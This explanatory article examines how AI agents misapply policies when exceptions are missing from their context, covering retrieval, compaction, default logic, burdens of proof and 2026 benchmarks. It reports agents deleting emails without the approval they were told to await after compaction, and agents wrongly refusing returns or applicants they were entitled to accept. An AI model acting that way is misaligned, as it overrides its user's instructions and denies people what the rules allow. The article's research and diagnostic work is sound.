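# Applying rules without their exceptions when an AI agent sees only part of a policy

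## Rules, exceptions and what an agent has in view

An AI agent can follow a written rule exactly and still decide wrongly if the rule has an exception in text the agent does not have. For example, a shop's agent might cite a real return deadline and get the dates right, but refuse a return that the shop's terms allow because the exception for members is on another page. An agent's policy is the full set of written rules meant to govern its actions in a task. Agents often see only part of their policy because a search returned one passage, a file exceeded a size limit, or a summary replaced the original text.

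### How policy text reaches an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in text and produces more of it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. An agent is an LLM with tools that let it search, open files, send email or issue refunds. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model produces a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model for the next pass.

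A model's context is the text it is given on a particular pass. The model also has what it learned in training, but that is unlikely to include one shop's current return terms. In practice, then, a clause can affect the agent's decision only if it is in the context at that moment. The maximum size of the context is called the context window, which Anthropic now sets at a million tokens for many of its models.

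Operators put some policy text in the system prompt, which precedes the conversation, and a short policy fits there in full. Coding agents also load instruction files. OpenAI's Codex combines files named AGENTS.md, starting with the user's general file and then going from the project's top folder down to the working folder. By default, it stops adding files when they total 32 KiB (about 5,000 words), according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. The most specific files come last and override the general ones, so a project that exceeds the limit would lose its special cases first and keep its general rules.

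Other files load only on demand. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a team can attach a rule to certain files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the rule enters the context when the agent reads a matching file, not every time it uses a tool. An agent that ran a command on those files without first reading one would presumably act without the rule in its context.

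Agents that work with large collections of documents need retrieval, in which software searches the collection and places the best-matching passages in the context. In the test tasks of *τ-Knowledge* (2026), for example, bank-support agents have to find their procedures among 698 documents. The software typically cuts each document into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the query in the same way and returns the chunks whose lists are closest to the query's. By default, the service described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* makes chunks of up to 800 tokens, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours, and returns at most ten results.

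A new chunk starts every 400 tokens, and any passage of up to 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) fits entirely within at least one chunk. If a rule and its exception together span more than 800 tokens, no chunk contains both. The exception must then rank among the ten results on its own similarity to the query, and it may not be similar at all.

*Why AI Agents Get the Right Facts but the Wrong Answer*, by the Salesforce engineers Shanmugam and Deb, illustrates this with a customer who asks about a broken washing machine, bought for $899 and now past the general 90-day return window. Washing machines count as major appliances, which have a 120-day window if they cost over $500 and the customer is a Gold or Platinum member. This customer is a Gold member. A search on a broken washing machine finds the 90-day policy but misses the passages about product classes and membership tiers, which seem to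 answer a different question. The agent refuses the return and cites the 90-day policy accurately, so anyone who checks the citation will probably trust the refusal more.

In long sessions, an agent may also see only part of a policy because it is working from notes or summaries. It can write notes to a file and read them back later, which developers call memory. It can also send out sub-agents, each of which may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary, often of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens according to Anthropic. When the context nears its limit, the usual remedy is compaction, where software replaces earlier parts of the session with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later", which could include an exception that hasn't been needed yet.

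What an agent can still see after compaction depends on the product. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file, but rules attached to particular files go into the summary with the rest of the conversation. It also re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. The agent would therefore get back at most the path of a long policy document it had opened early on. When Claude Code shortens a long skill file (packaged instructions for one kind of job), it keeps the start. Writers tend to put exceptions after the rule they qualify, so this kind of cut is more likely to remove the exception than the rule.

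### One policy and two returns

Take an invented shop with a policy of three sentences:

> The shop refuses returns after 30 days. Members may return goods for a year. The member period does not cover clearance goods.

An exception is a clause that removes a case from a rule that would otherwise cover it. The sentence about members is an exception to the 30-day limit. The sentence about clearance goods is an exception to the member period, so it puts those goods back under the 30-day limit.

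A scope condition states the people, things, times or places to which a rule applies. "Members" is one, because it limits who gets a year to return an item. A precondition is something that must be true or done before a rule permits an action. Membership is also a precondition for the agent, which may accept a return on day 60 only if the customer is a member and has to look up the account to find out. A rule seems to apply more widely than it does when the agent can't see a scope condition, and a necessary check seems unnecessary when it can't see a precondition.

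Now suppose that a member brings something back on day 60.

| Goods | Full policy | First sentence alone | First two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accept | Refuse (wrongful refusal) | Accept (right) |
| Clearance | Refuse | Refuse (right by luck) | Accept (wrongful permission) |

A wrongful refusal denies or withholds something the full policy allows, and a wrongful permission allows or does something it forbids. In every cell, the agent has correctly applied the policy sentences it has.

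The lucky cell can mislead anyone testing such an agent. With only the 30-day sentence, the agent refuses the clearance return. That is also the correct answer under the full policy, but it depends on two sentences the agent never had. A tester who tried only clearance goods would conclude that the agent handles members' returns well. In the clearance row, adding a true and relevant sentence also turns a right answer into a wrong one, so having more of the policy in the context doesn't guarantee a better decision if a relevant clause is still missing.

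Wrongful refusals probably also come to light more often than wrongly accepted clearance returns, because only the refused member has a reason to complain.

A partial view is a context that contains some of the policy but not every clause relevant to the case, so whether a context is partial depends on the case. The policy's first two sentences are enough for ordinary goods but only a partial view for clearance goods. An agent that had only those two sentences could not tell this from them.

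### Four failures that look alike

Suppose the shop learns that its agent refused to take back a member's ordinary goods on day 60. The conversation with the customer would read the same under at least four explanations.

The exception may never have been loaded. The search may not have returned it, a size limit may have kept it out, or a later step may have left it out of the text sent to the model even though the search found it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts this last case separately, as a packing failure. The exception can also be lost long before any customer appears. Shanmugam and Deb consider a company that converts its documents into a structured map of linked facts and leaves out the membership condition, which no search of that map can then recover. Sometimes the gap is visible. In *LLM-Based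 Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a checker built on a language model made 396 checks of loan applications against a bank's rules and marked 25 "missing information", mainly because a rule referred to another document that the checker could not open.

Compaction can also remove an exception that was in the agent's context. This matters most for a standing constraint, an instruction that limits how an agent works for the rest of a session, such as an instruction to delete nothing without approval. Losing one was the reported cause of an inbox deletion in February 2026. The agent had complied earlier in the session, so a log of its early behaviour would look reassuring.

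A third explanation is that the model had the exception in its context but did not use it, or misapplied it. Loading a clause does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether models act on facts they can recall. The study gave 16 systems conversations that revealed users' preferences, such as a peanut allergy. It then asked for each preference directly and, separately, set a task to which the preference was relevant, such as recommending a Thai dish. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its context, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, acted on 16%. These were personal preferences, and the tasks gave no hint that one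 was relevant, so the figures should not carry over directly to rules that an agent has been told to apply.

Finally, the exception may never have been written down. The shop's staff all know that members get a year, but the policy document has only the 30-day sentence. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline rules in τ²-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, and found that gaps in the rules affected 7 of the 50 tasks. One clause lets an agent offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents thought the booking had to be changed or cancelled first, so they withheld the compensation, but the benchmark's answer key included it. On the two tasks that depended on this clause, three models passed one run out of 24. The benchmark scored the other 23 runs as agent errors, although the agents' reading was defensible.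 *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) includes such unwritten exceptions among the gaps it studies.

An agent has a partial view of a policy, in the strict sense, only when an exception exists but is missing from its context, either because it was never loaded or because compaction removed it. An agent that overlooks a clause in its context has the whole policy in view, and so does an agent whose policy never included the clause. These problems need largely different fixes. Better search does not help a model that ignores the results, and neither better search nor a better model can supply an exception that nobody wrote.

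### The rerun test

An evaluator can tell these apart by rerunning the same case with the full policy, with the excerpt the agent had when it decided, and with that excerpt plus the missing clause. The facts of the case have to stay fixed. If the agent did not know the customer was a member, it would refuse the return under any version of the policy, and the error would come from the customer record.

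| What went wrong | Full policy | Excerpt | Excerpt plus missing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception never loaded, or removed | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Exception present but unused or misapplied | Usually wrong | Wrong | Nothing missing; repeating the clause may help |
| Exception never written | Wrong by the shop's intention | Wrong | No clause exists to add |

The test does not distinguish an exception that was never loaded from one that compaction removed, because in both cases the clause is absent when the agent decides. Telling them apart requires searching the session log for the clause. The tester also has to add every missing clause that bears on the case. A tester who added only the member sentence to the 30-day sentence would produce a wrongful permission for clearance goods and might well blame the model.

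Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran something close to this test. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. With the same summaries and the instruction restated, it did so in 13. The partial view thus accounted for most of the unapproved deletions, but in those 13 sessions the agent deleted emails even with the instruction in its context. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Of the 75 that lost it, 28 had deletions when the instruction was not restated, and in the other 47 the agent happened to delete nothing.

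Their larger evaluation corrects for luck. It compares how often a model complies with a constraint under four contexts: the full history with the constraint, the full history without it, the compacted history, and a compacted history with the constraint added just before the question. The last three give a score for how much of the constraint's effect survives compaction:

$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{without}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{without}}}$$

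Each $c$ is a rate of compliance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model picks the compliant option 40% of the time when no constraint exists, 90% when the constraint is restated and 50% after compaction. The score is (50 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.2, even though the model complied half the time after compaction. A single case has no rate to subtract, so the practical substitute is a second case on which the missing clause changes the answer, such as one about ordinary goods instead of clearance goods.

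The added clause normally goes at the end, next to the question, where a model is least likely to overlook it, so success there is a best case. The full policy is also a demanding control if it is long. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, retrieving more chunks put the needed evidence into the context more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of chunks and then fell. An agent that fails with the full policy but succeeds with the excerpt plus the clause can evidently apply the clause, and probably lost track of it in the longer text.

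A single run of each version is also weak evidence. In Cao's audit, results varied 1.6 times as much between repeated trials of the same task on tasks with gaps in the rules as on other tasks. Each of the three contexts therefore needs several runs, so that rates can be compared rather than single results.

If the developer can inspect what the system stored, some of this work can run automatically. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, test memory systems with facts of the form "Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation", which a system may store as the plain statement that Sylas draws elaborate maps. When an answer is wrong, a second model checks in a fixed order whether any trace of the fact is in the store, whether the condition survived, whether the search returned the entry, and whether the answering model used it. On 100 hand-graded examples, the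 second model identified the type of error correctly 98.4% of the time. The order matters because a search cannot return a condition that is missing from the stored note. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts both a note that the search missed and a note that lacked the necessary detail as retrieval failures. This can rule out the answering model as the cause, but it doesn't show whether to repair the search or the notes.

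## What logic and law say about exceptions that are not in view

Unlike a tester who reruns a case, an agent deciding from an excerpt doesn't know which clause is missing. It has to assume something about the rest of the policy, usually that no exception applies. Logicians and lawyers studied when that assumption is safe long before language models existed, because databases and courts also depend on it.

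### Rules that hold unless something defeats them

A rule is defeasible if it holds unless something defeats it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the word from property law in a 1949 paper. In *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, Loui (1995) calls that paper perhaps the first clear statement of the idea. In one of Hart's examples, a student who has learned that a contract needs an offer and an acceptance still has to learn what can follow the word "unless", such as fraud or duress. In 1961 Hart wrote that such exceptions can't be listed exhaustively, and that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless . . .' is still a rule" (quoted in Finkelstein, 2000, *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*).

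The invented shop's returns policy has one "unless" inside another. For goods that come back after 30 days but within a year, it amounts to this:

$$\text{refuse} \iff \text{late} \land \lnot(\text{member} \land \lnot\text{clearance})$$

The shop refuses late returns, except from members returning non-clearance goods. For an agent that lacks the clearance sentence, the condition for refusal is "late and not member". For an agent that lacks both exceptions, it is just "late". Both conditions are complete, so an agent cannot tell from their form that anything is missing.

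Classical logic can express a rule and its exceptions as one formula, but it doesn't work well when they are separate sentences. "The shop refuses every late return" and "the shop accepts every member's return within a year" contradict each other for a member who returns an item on day 60. Classical logic is also monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But many legal conclusions are valid on present knowledge and fail if a known exception turns out to apply, as Grimmelmann (2022) explains in *Programming Languages and Law*.

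Default logic is one way to reason with such rules. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, set it out in a report that became a journal article in 1980. A default rule has a condition to establish, a condition that need only be consistent with what is known, and a conclusion. The 30-day limit could look like this:

$$\frac{\text{late} : \lnot\text{excepted}}{\text{refuse}}$$

A returns rule can be written as a default: if the return is late and nothing known contradicts "not excepted", conclude "refuse". Suppose the reasoner also has the rule that a member with ordinary goods is excepted. While it doesn't know whether the customer is a member, it concludes "refuse". Once it learns that the customer is a member with ordinary goods, "excepted" follows, which blocks the default, and the reasoner must withdraw the refusal. Reiter describes default conclusions as beliefs that later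 observations may modify or reject.

This works well when the reasoner is missing a fact, but an agent with a partial view of the policy is missing a rule. If it never received the sentence that connects membership to "excepted", it will still refuse after learning that the customer is a member. The words "unless excepted" may still be useful, because "refuse late returns unless excepted" gives the agent a reason to look for exceptions that "refuse late returns" does not.

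### When "none found" means "none"

A program that applies such a rule needs a way to establish that no exception applies. The standard method is negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every way of proving it has failed. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) used this method to encode most of the 1981 act in a form of Prolog, a programming language built from rules of the form "A if B and C". Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help.

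Section 11(1) of the act made certain people British citizens on the day the act came into force, "subject to subsection (2)", which excluded some of them. The program has a separate rule for who is "prevented by 11.2", and the rule for 11(1) ends with the condition that the person is not prevented by 11.2. If the program tries every way to prove that someone is prevented and fails, it treats that person as a citizen.

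Sergot and colleagues justify this step with the closed-world assumption, under which anything not known is false. Reiter (1977) had defined it more exactly in *On Closed World Data Bases*, where a positive statement about particular things is assumed false if no proof of it exists. The assumption suits an airline's full timetable, where a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist, but not a single page, because the flight may be listed on another. Slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a minimal example. Under closed-world reasoning, a text that contains only *p* implies that *q* is false, and adding *q* to the text removes that conclusion.

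An agent can therefore infer "no exception" from "none found" only if the text contains every exception and the search can find any exception in it. Prolog meets the second condition because its "not", known as negation as failure, succeeds only after every way of proving the statement has failed. A document search that returns only the ten closest chunks can miss an exception that is in the document store. Even if the store is complete, negation as failure does not justify treating an empty result from such a search as a failed proof.

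An agent given text from a policy needs some information about how that text relates to the whole, for example that it is the entire document or that it breaks off in the middle of a section. Suppose one shop's whole policy is "the shop refuses returns after 30 days", while another shop's policy has all three sentences. If an agent in each shop sees only that first sentence, their contexts are identical. But when a member brings back ordinary goods on day 60, the first shop's agent should refuse the return and the second's should accept it, so no method of reasoning from the sentence alone can be right in both shops.

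A policy can state whether its list of exceptions is complete. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, points out that negation as failure turns every "if" into an "only if", whether or not the drafter meant it. Given "members are excepted", the program behaves as though only members are. Kowalski would allow negation as failure only where someone has explicitly declared that all the clauses on a given point are present. The Nationality Act has a clause of this kind in section 37(4), under which nobody could be a Commonwealth citizen or British subject "otherwise than under this Act". Similarly, a shop could write "the only exceptions to the 30-day limit are in sections 4 and 9". An agent that retrieved this sentence would know to check those two sections and no others, provided the shop updated the sentence whenever it added an exception elsewhere.

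Sergot and colleagues wrote that it is "notoriously difficult" in law to find every provision that might bear on a case, and that negation as failure must be abandoned where the closed-world assumption is unreasonable. They also found a place in the act where negation as failure gave the reverse of the intended answer. Section 1(2) is meant to protect newborns found abandoned in the UK by treating them as having a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that uses negation as failure throughout can't prove that the infant has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the infant has none. It then treats this conclusion as the contrary having been shown, and denies citizenship.

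So it matters which statement a program has to fail to prove. If it can't find a qualifying parent, it should still presume that the infant is a citizen unless it can prove that neither parent qualifies. Sergot and colleagues achieved this by having the program check the parents' status only after both had been identified. They also noticed that if the parents turned up later and neither qualified, the conclusion that the child was a citizen would have to be withdrawn, but the act had no provision for that. An agent has a similar problem if it pays a refund or deletes a file because it found no exception, and the exception turns up later.

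### The chance that an unseen exception applies

Most agents are somewhere between a complete policy and a single sentence, so it helps to put numbers on the risk. Let $q$ be the chance that an exception applies to the case, before the agent has seen any text. Let $c$ be the chance that the excerpt would show the exception if one applied. Assume that the excerpt never shows an exception that isn't real. An exception then applies unseen with probability $q(1-c)$, and the agent sees no exception with probability $1-qc$, which gives:

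$$P(\text{exception applies} \mid \text{none seen}) = \frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}$$

In an example with invented numbers, an exception applies to 200 of 1,000 late returns. If the agent's search finds the exception in half of the cases where one applies, the agent sees an exception in 100 cases and none in the other 900. An exception applies to 100 of those 900, or 11.1%. If the search finds it in 95% of the cases where one applies, the agent sees no exception in 810 cases, and one applies to 10 of them, or 1.2%.

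Reading on is worthwhile when it costs less than this chance multiplied by the loss from a wrong decision. The table is for a case where $q$ is 0.2, reading on costs $1, and doing so settles the question.

| Chance the excerpt would show the exception ($c$) | Chance that one applies, though none was seen | Loss above which reading on pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $5 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | $9 |
| 0.8 | 4.8% | $21 |
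| 0.95 | 1.2% | $81 |

If wrongly refusing to take back the $899 washing machine costs the shop even a tenth of its price, every row favours reading on.

If reading on would reveal a hidden exception only some of the time, its value falls in proportion. This matters most when the agent reads on by querying the same search tool again. Two independent searches that each find half of the exceptions would together find three-quarters, and the remaining chance of a hidden exception would drop from 11.1% to 5.9%. But an exception whose wording doesn't resemble the first query may not resemble a rephrased one either. If both searches miss the same clauses, the chance stays at 11.1%. Opening the whole document takes more reading, but it should reveal nearly any exception written there.

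Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, warn that reliable numbers are usually unavailable for legal evidence. An operator is better placed to measure $c$, by counting how often the search returns the clause in cases with known exceptions. Measuring $q$ is harder because it depends on the facts of the case. An average $q$ of 20% across all customers could be close to zero for non-members and close to 100% for members with ordinary goods. An agent that sees "Gold member" in an account should probably raise its estimate of $q$ even if it has read nothing about Gold members, because shops rarely create a membership tier without benefits.

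### Where drafters put exceptions

How often an excerpt includes the exception also depends on how the policy was drafted. Lawyers in common-law countries read a provision together with the rest of its act, and section 1(1) of the Nationality Act shows why. In its 1981 wording, a person born in the UK after the act came into force was a British citizen if, at the time of birth, "his father or mother" was a British citizen or settled in the UK. The sentence looks complete and doesn't refer to any exception.

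Sergot and colleagues encoded it that way at first but had to change it when they reached the later sections. Under section 50(9), a man was the "father" only of his legitimate children. Under section 47, the parents' later marriage could make a child legitimate. Under section 48, a parent who had died before the birth could still qualify in some circumstances. A reader with only section 1(1) would have wrongly counted some children as citizens and wrongly excluded others.

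Section 50(2) defined "settled" partly by whether a person was "ordinarily resident", and under section 50(5) nobody was ordinarily resident while in the country in breach of the immigration laws. Kowalski calls section 50(5) an exception without any rules, because it belongs to no rule in particular and applies wherever the act uses the phrase. A child's citizenship could depend on section 50(5), but it mentions neither children nor citizenship, so a search for passages about children born in the UK would probably rank it low.

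Some exceptions are easier to trace because drafters mark which rule gives way. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (Lim, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of doing this. A drafter can put "subject to section 9" in the general rule, which points the reader to the exception, or put "despite section 3" (or "notwithstanding section 3") in the exception, in which case the general rule need not mention it. The legal effect can be the same, but an agent that retrieves only the general rule is warned of the exception only in the first case. The absence of "subject to" is therefore weak evidence that a rule has no exceptions, unless the drafter is known to use it every time.

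Lim and colleagues built a small language for legal rules. Its software first converts each "despite" into a "subject to" on the rule that gives way. Their example has three rules, which set speed limits for ordinary cars on workdays, cars on highways and sports cars. After the conversion, each rule was subject to one of the others in a circle that nobody could have found by reading any one rule, so none of them could take final priority.

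An operator could do the same conversion before cutting a policy into chunks. If section 9 begins "notwithstanding section 3", the operator adds "subject to section 9" to section 3. Those few extra words give the agent a reason to fetch section 9, if its tools can fetch a section by number. Definitions take more work because the pointer has to go in every place that uses the defined term. Kowalski notes that in a long text it is generally harder to find every rule that relies on a concept than every rule that establishes it.

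### Whether an exception is part of its rule

Legal philosophers disagree about whether an exception is separate from its rule or a part of the rule written elsewhere. In "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991), Frederick Schauer argued that they are not separate. As Finkelstein quotes him, "there is no logical distinction between exceptions and what they are exceptions to". On his account, we speak of an exception when the available words happen to be broader than the rule's aim. "No fornication" and "no sexual relations except with your spouse" forbid the same thing, but only the second is worded with an exception. Ronald Dworkin had earlier taken a similar view, holding that an accurate statement of a rule includes its exceptions and that a statement without them is incomplete.

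On the other side, Joseph Raz treats the ban on assault and the permission to defend oneself as two conflicting rules. Finkelstein develops this into a general account. If a rule fails to serve its own purpose in some case, changing the outcome corrects the rule. A true exception arises when a sound rule applies but has to yield to another rule or principle with a different purpose. Allowing self-defense therefore doesn't mean that the ban on assault needs correcting.

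The two views give the same answer to anyone with the whole policy, since the formula for the shop's returns is the same under both. They differ on what an excerpt is. If Schauer and Dworkin are right, an agent with only the 30-day sentence has a fragment of a rule, and telling a customer "our policy is 30 days" misstates the policy. If Raz and Finkelstein are right, the agent has a complete and valid rule and can quote it accurately, but can't yet say that it decides the case. The Salesforce washing-machine example fits the second view well, because the citation was correct but the refusal was wrong.

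Each view also suggests a different way to store a policy. If exceptions are part of the rule, it makes sense to store each rule with all its conditions written in, so that no search can return the rule without its exceptions. If exceptions are separate rules, it makes sense to store them as separate entries, with links between them and a stated order of priority. Writing the conditions into each rule is safer for short policies, but it gets unwieldy when one exception, such as self-defence, qualifies dozens of rules.

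If Finkelstein is right that true exceptions come from purposes other than the rule's own, many of them will appear under other headings and use other words. Suppose the shop recalls a heater that can catch fire and asks customers to bring it back at any time. The recall notice is about safety and may never mention the 30-day limit, so a search for "late return" could easily miss it. Conditions that refine the rule's own aim, such as a longer period for large appliances, are more likely to appear near the rule, though a search can miss those too, as in the washing-machine case.

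Hart claimed that exceptions can't be listed exhaustively. In *The Exception Proves the Rule*, Holton offers a logical framework in which such open-ended rules can still bind people, but *Exceptions and Supersession* argues that the framework fails. If Hart was right about the law, even someone who has read all of it can't be sure that no exception applies. A shop can still limit this uncertainty for its agent by declaring that only written exceptions count and that a person decides anything else.

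### Who has to raise an exception

Even if the two descriptions of a rule are logically equivalent, the choice between them can decide who loses an American criminal case when the evidence is inconclusive. The prosecution has to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Finkelstein explains that if "not in self-defence" is one of those elements, the prosecution has to prove that too, but if self-defence is a separate defence, a state may make the defendant prove it.

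Duarte d'Almeida (2013), in *A Proof-Based Account of Legal Exceptions*, builds a theory of exceptions on this point, and a later book develops it. As quoted in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books' *Allowing For Exceptions*, he says that a defeasible decision depends on nobody having established, to the required standard, that there is an exception, and doesn't require anyone to have established that there is none. Schauer reviewed the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*Allowing for Exceptions*) and found its argument about burdens of proof convincing, although the book rejects the view he took in 1991.

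Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue, from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the court in the end. Prakken and Sartor give the example of a plaintiff who claims that a contract exists and has to prove the offer and the acceptance. A defendant who pleads insanity to escape the contract has both burdens on that issue. If there is no evidence of insanity, the court must assume the defendant was sane, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff still wins. In a murder trial the burdens are usually split. The defence has to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing was not in self-defence.

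Courts routinely presume that no exception applies. This is reasonable largely because the other party has a strong motive to raise any exception and a chance to do so before judgment, so the practice does not by itself show that an agent may presume the same. Suppose again, in the formula, that $q$ is 0.2 and that the court's own materials would show an applicable exception half the time. If an opponent would raise an applicable exception nine times out of ten, independently of those materials, then the opponent's silence cuts the chance of a hidden exception from 11.1% to 1.2%. Raising $c$ from 0.5 to 0.95 would have the same effect.

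An agent often has no such opponent. When it deletes emails or updates records in the background, nobody is there to object. A customer asking about a return may know that she is a member but not that members get a year to return items. She is also unlikely to object if the agent wrongly approves a return, and the shop, which bears the loss, isn't in the conversation. The argument from courts works best when the agent wrongly refuses a customer who knows the policy well. Complaints and appeals can correct some errors afterwards, but only if someone notices them and the shop can still reverse them.

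The comparison has a more basic problem, which is that the burdens Prakken and Sartor describe concern facts. The defendant has to show that she was insane, but nobody has to prove that insanity is an exception to the rules of contract, because courts are expected to know or find the law. A court presumes that an exception it knows about doesn't apply to the person in front of it. An agent with a partial view presumes that the policy has no exceptions beyond those in its excerpt, and the rules on burdens of proof don't support that presumption. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, found that law's ways of assigning burdens don't carry over easily to philosophy, and applying them to agents needs similar care.

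The law also requires more caution when one side is absent. In many common-law jurisdictions, a lawyer who appears before a judge without the opposing side must disclose the material facts that hurt their own client's case. The closest equivalent for an agent would be to look for any exception before it acts, and to tell the customer or its operator which parts of the policy it has not read.

If the agent can't read any further, it has to pass the case to a person or guess, based on how much harm each error would do. At an 11.1% chance of a hidden exception, refusing is the better guess unless a wrongful refusal does more than eight times as much harm as a wrongful acceptance. Deleting emails is different, because leaving them alone for an hour does little harm and deleting the wrong ones may be permanent. Schauer's review contrasts settings where people may do anything that isn't prohibited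 with settings where they may do only what is authorised. An agent that can't see a prohibition will go ahead in the first kind of setting, while one that can't see a permission will hold back in the second, and holding back is usually easier to put right.

The split burden in murder trials may be a better model for an agent than the contract case. British prosecutors don't have to anticipate every possible defence. An agent likewise can't investigate every exception before it refuses a return, but a small amount of evidence would be enough to require a check. If the account shows a membership, or the customer mentions a recall, the agent would have to rule out the exception before relying on the general rule. This model's weakness is that the agent has to recognise the evidence without having read the clause that makes it relevant.

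## How well models apply exceptions when they have the whole policy

An agent with the whole policy in its context can still misapply or ignore a clause. An evaluator needs to know how often this happens before attributing errors to a partial view. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent decides 15% of cases wrongly with the full policy and 25% when it works from search results. Perfect search would probably remove about 10 points of the 25% error rate, leaving 15%. Five benchmarks published in 2026 give some idea of how common errors are with the full policy, although in some of them the agent has to open the rule documents itself and may not have read everything.

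### A chain of exceptions in one prompt

The cleanest test gives the model the full text of the rules and the facts of the case in a single prompt. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) wrote 225 cases for such a test in *Confidently Wrong*, covering two requirements of UK nationality law, an invented statute on spacecraft crews and an insurance wording modelled on real clauses. The paper comes from Aethis, which has a commercial interest in showing that models make mistakes because its own rule engine is one of the systems compared.

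The spacecraft statute requires at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt, but not for orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission. An applicant therefore meets this requirement under the following condition:

$$(\text{hours} \ge 500 \land \text{licence}) \lor (\text{age} \ge 60 \land \lnot\text{orbital}) \lor (\text{hours} \ge 1000)$$

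A 60-year-old with 600 hours and no licence may join a suborbital mission but not an orbital one. With 1,000 hours, the same person could join either.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly and wrongly refused the applicant in the other seven. One of these applicants was 59 and had 1,000 hours but no licence. Most of the models tested seemed to treat the exemption for experience as though it depended on age. Simpson and colleagues then ran each of the seven cases ten more times, and Opus 4.6 got all 70 runs wrong. Random variation can't explain that, and a majority vote over several runs would not have helped.

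A month later most of these errors had gone, although the model's name and the prompt were the same.

| Model | Correct in March 2026 | Correct in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not rerun |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 |

Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to silent updates by the model providers. That may be right, but their test software had also affected some scores. They raised an earlier score for GPT-5.3 from 3 of 11 to 7 of 11 after finding that the software had cut off some answers, and they withdrew a result for GPT-5.4 that they couldn't reproduce. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that a model that passed its tests one month will pass them the next, even if its name hasn't changed.

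The strongest models made no mistakes on rules with less nesting. The English-language requirement for UK citizenship has several alternative routes and exemptions, but no exceptions nested three deep, and the three frontier models tested on it each got all 43 cases right. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, got 21 right. The invented shop's returns policy, with one exception inside another, is probably closer to the citizenship requirement than to the spacecraft statute, so a strong model that has all three sentences should very rarely misapply the policy to a member's clearance goods.

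### Applying an exception that doesn't apply

The March errors were all wrongful refusals, so Simpson and colleagues tried a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but wrongful permissions rose from zero to 20, and correct answers fell from 61 to 44. The model wrongly passed applicants with 499 flight hours, applicants with expired medical certificates, and over-60s on orbital missions.

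The reminder apparently made the model more likely to grant exemptions but no better at identifying who qualified. This result comes from one prompt, and the effect was much smaller on GPT-5.4, which made only one error with the reminder. Worked examples or a step-by-step procedure might work better. Still, an operator who adds "remember to check for exceptions" to a prompt should test it on cases where no exception applies as well as cases where one does.

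Models made a similar error on the insurance cases without any reminder. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, though it covers other property that the part damages when it fails. It doesn't cover property that builders damage to reach the defect, unless the project is worth at least £100 million. That extra cover excludes design defects unless the project is worth at least £500 million. In April, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder cases on this wording and ran four model configurations on them. Three of the four applied the large-project exception to approve a claim on a £200 million project, although the claim never met the basic conditions for cover, according to the answer key. GPT-5.4 made this error at its default setting, where it answered at once, but not at a setting that made it reason first. The answer key is open to some doubt because Simpson, who isn't a lawyer,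 wrote it, and no construction-insurance specialist checked it.

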